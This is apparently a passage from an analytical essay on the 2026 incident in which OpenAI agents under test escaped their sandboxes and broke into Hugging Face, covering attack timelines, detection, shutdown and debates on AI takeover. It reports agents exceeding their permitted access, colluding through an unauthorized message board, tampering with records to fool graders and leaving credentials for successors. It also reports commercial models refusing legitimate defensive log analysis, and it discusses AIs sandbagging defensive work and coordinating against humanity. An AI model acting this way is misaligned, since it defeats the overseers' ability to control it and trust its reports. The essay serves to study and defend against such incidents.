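| 1,000 | 78.5 hours |

A defender that works 10% faster gains less than an hour, and one that works twice as fast gains six hours. Defenders who waited five days would have to remove more than 120,000 footholds an hour just to keep up.

Defenders gain little time if they don't remove every foothold. If they clear 99% and then stop, the remaining 1% grows back to the original number in about 40 hours.

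Real intrusions grow less smoothly than this. They slow down when few machines are left to capture and speed up suddenly when one stolen password opens hundreds of accounts. A single company rarely has enough machines for 20 doublings, so the example best describes an attack that spreads across many networks that share the same flaws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that it meant to keep off the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

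| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through an internal service | An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity around that time |
| June 26–27 | Took over that service and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline and fixed some weaknesses |
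| July 8 | Found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests the day before |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to the attack |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Willison (2026) worked out from a talk by OpenAI that they went from a single foothold to control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

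OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behavior at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

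OpenAI's repairs in early July gave it only a few days before agents found new ways around its controls, the day after the tests resumed. This resembles the example of a 99% clean-up, except that the agents didn't have to spread from the remaining footholds, because OpenAI itself started new agents. Some of these new agents came from a model that had already learned in training that such shortcuts could work.

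### Noticing an attack and finding its source

Hugging Face used AI it had already installed to detect the attack. SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model separated significant signals from routine activity in the company's security data, and that connections between those signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used other agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this analysis took hours instead of days.

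A team of people could hardly have kept up without such tools. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or about 160 an hour for four and a half days.

Hugging Face could tell that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 it contacted Hugging Face again because it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had left, and it wanted those credentials canceled. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while responding to the attack, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

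OpenAI found the source a week after the attack ended, and more than three weeks after the alert of June 27. In the earlier example, a week allows 28 doublings, enough for an attacker to run out of targets. Finding the source might have taken much longer if the companies hadn't shared their evidence, since each had only part of it. Two rival governments in the same position might have suspected each other and shared nothing.

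OpenAI's early failures were mostly errors of judgment. Its monitoring tool worked on June 27, and investigators found the message board, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Better detection software would not have helped much if staff still regarded the activity as a normal part of a hacking test.

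In a second case, which took longer to discover, an agent reached Australian Medicare files in June 2026 and OpenAI learned of it only in August. An attacker that wanted to keep its access could have used that gap of at least a month to prepare new ways back in.

### Defensive AI that is ready and allowed to act

Yudkowsky doubts that defenders will have the right AI in place beforehand. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before it was needed. Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, since its detection system was running before the agents arrived, but a company has a commercial reason to protect its own servers. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for defenses that benefit everyone and nobody in particular has to pay for, such as clean air in public buildings.

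Hugging Face first sent the records of the attack to commercial frontier models, but their safety rules restricted the analysis because the records were full of attack commands. The attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards, so at first the rules limited only the defender. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, according to SC Media.

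The case supports Buterin's view that defenders need access to capable models that no single company controls. It also directly tests, on a small scale, whether slightly weaker defenders can cope. GLM-5.2 had done about as well on AISI's hacking tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, while the attack came mainly from an internal OpenAI model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 was good enough to help reconstruct the attack. Stopping an attack in progress is harder, because the defender has to act before it fully understands what is happening.

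A defensive AI that has to ask a person before it disconnects a machine will lose time. If the person is asleep and takes eight hours to answer, an attacker whose footholds double every six hours will have 2.5 times as many by then. An AI that can act alone is faster, but its mistakes can do as much harm as an attack. In the Alias Robotics tests, for example, the defending agents made every server on a network unreachable. A sensible compromise might be to let the AI take easily reversed actions on its own, such as isolating one machine for an hour, and to require approval for the rest.

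OpenAI already offered its customers a tool of this kind, an AI reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, but had not used it in the hacking tests. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These experiments were preliminary. The agents also had not been trying to get past the reviewer, so it might do worse against agents that knew about it.

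People can also be an effective check when nothing happens without their approval. In a UK test, an agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the human maintainer who decides which changes to accept rejected it. The maintainer didn't have to match the agent's speed, because the code could do nothing until someone approved it. This protection weakens as submissions increase and tired reviewers approve them without reading closely, or hand the job to another AI.

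### Defenders that share the attacker's flaws or goals

Shared weaknesses make it easier to defeat many defenders at once and harder for them to detect an attack. Ten defensive systems that each detect half of all attacks would together miss about one attack in a thousand if they failed independently, but half of all attacks if they were copies of one model with the same blind spots.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski, doubted that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would provide enough variety, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. He also pointed out that the defensive technology in Buterin's argument would come from AI. If the best systems all worked together against people, they could avoid building any device that would hinder them, or build it badly.

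Davidson thought people might catch an AI that was withholding its best defensive ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that was missing from the AI's list, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo expected the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects and quietly neglect the few that mattered, while people argued about whether the omissions meant anything. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company already distrusted its AI. Their disagreement is therefore about whether people would become suspicious early enough, and OpenAI's staff were not very suspicious on June 27.

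AI systems from different developers might also choose to work together. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that several superintelligences, if all of them were misaligned, would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another reader suggested that people could break up such an alliance by offering one member a larger share. If three AIs won together, each would get a third of the world's future resources, but people could promise 80% to one that helped defeat the other two. An AI that was sure of winning either way would do better to accept if it thought it had more than a 42% chance of receiving the promised share.

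Thane Ruthenis replied that such a deal would be worthless to humanity, since people couldn't enforce it or check that the AI meant to keep it. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer so much. Even a successful deal would leave one misaligned AI controlling most of the world, so people would only have chosen which AI took over. The AIs would have similar trouble trusting each other, though, unless they could inspect each other's code well enough to predict what their partners would do.

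Differences among the AIs would make a conspiracy harder to keep secret. If each of ten systems has a 10% chance of reporting the plot to people, and they decide independently, all ten stay silent only 35% of the time. If they reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, the plot stays secret 90% of the time.

The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can cooperate when nobody intends them to. OpenAI trains some of its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that the agents did the same without it. They turned to one another mostly when they were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

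This cooperation extended beyond a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the attack and used the message board. On July 19, agents from another OpenAI model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A rogue system could leave such keys for its successors on purpose.

All of these models came from the same company, and the agents had the same kind of task, so their cooperation is weak evidence that rival companies' systems would unite against people. The AI systems on the other side did what their users asked. According to an investigator's thread that The Code reposted, the outside team had no strong reason to think the AIs helping its inquiry would try to undermine it. People could still use AI to investigate AI in 2026, but the same investigator expected this kind of oversight to get harder.

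### Shutting down the hardware

On July 20, OpenAI could act within hours because it controlled the computers that ran the agents. It blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores they had used for messages. Finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 it found one more version, in light use, and shut that down too.

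The hardware's owner therefore needed nine days to finish, even with full legal authority and no resistance from the model. A system that had copied itself to rented or stolen computers in several countries would be much harder to remove. Defenders would have to find each copy and persuade a local company or government to act, and any copies they missed could spread again in the meantime.

Governments could prepare by building the means to find and switch off dangerous systems anywhere. Buterin distrusts this approach because a powerful AI could take over centralized defenses and use them to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo would also choose armor where it is available, but he points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since it can't give everyone body armor. He thinks superintelligence is similar and that people have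 to make sure the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

Both approaches look useful for the models of 2026. A shutdown system also doesn't have to be centralized. Each data center could have staff who can cut the power by hand, so there would be no single switch for an attacker to capture.

Somebody must also be willing to use the off switch. A company that shuts down its best model loses income and perhaps its lead, and it may be relying on the same model for its security. The people in charge are least likely to act in the situation that worries Kokotajlo most, where both the company and the government trust a superintelligence that is deceiving them. He thinks the AI would then be in a stronger position than its opponents as well as being more skilled.

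### Why none of these incidents was a bid for control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Hugging Face first inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the outside investigators concluded the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents' work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

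The agents created administrator accounts that helped them keep their access, but they made little effort to hide from people. They sometimes tampered with their own records. OpenAI found that they did this to fool the automated graders, and saw little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. The investigators rated the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than human researchers'.

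The other two cases were further from an attempt to take control. Access to Medicare files gives an agent information but no authority over the Australian government or anyone else. The malicious code in the UK case was part of a test, and it failed at the first human check.

These incidents are still a fair test of how quickly people notice and respond, because an attempt to seize control could begin with the same steps. The agents had administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems, and a system with larger aims could have used that access to hide or to interfere with the training of later models. People would probably have responded more slowly to such a system, because it would have avoided overloading a service and setting off alarms. But OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions and harness it uses in its products. It found that a model's tendency to break into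 systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold with both in place.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.
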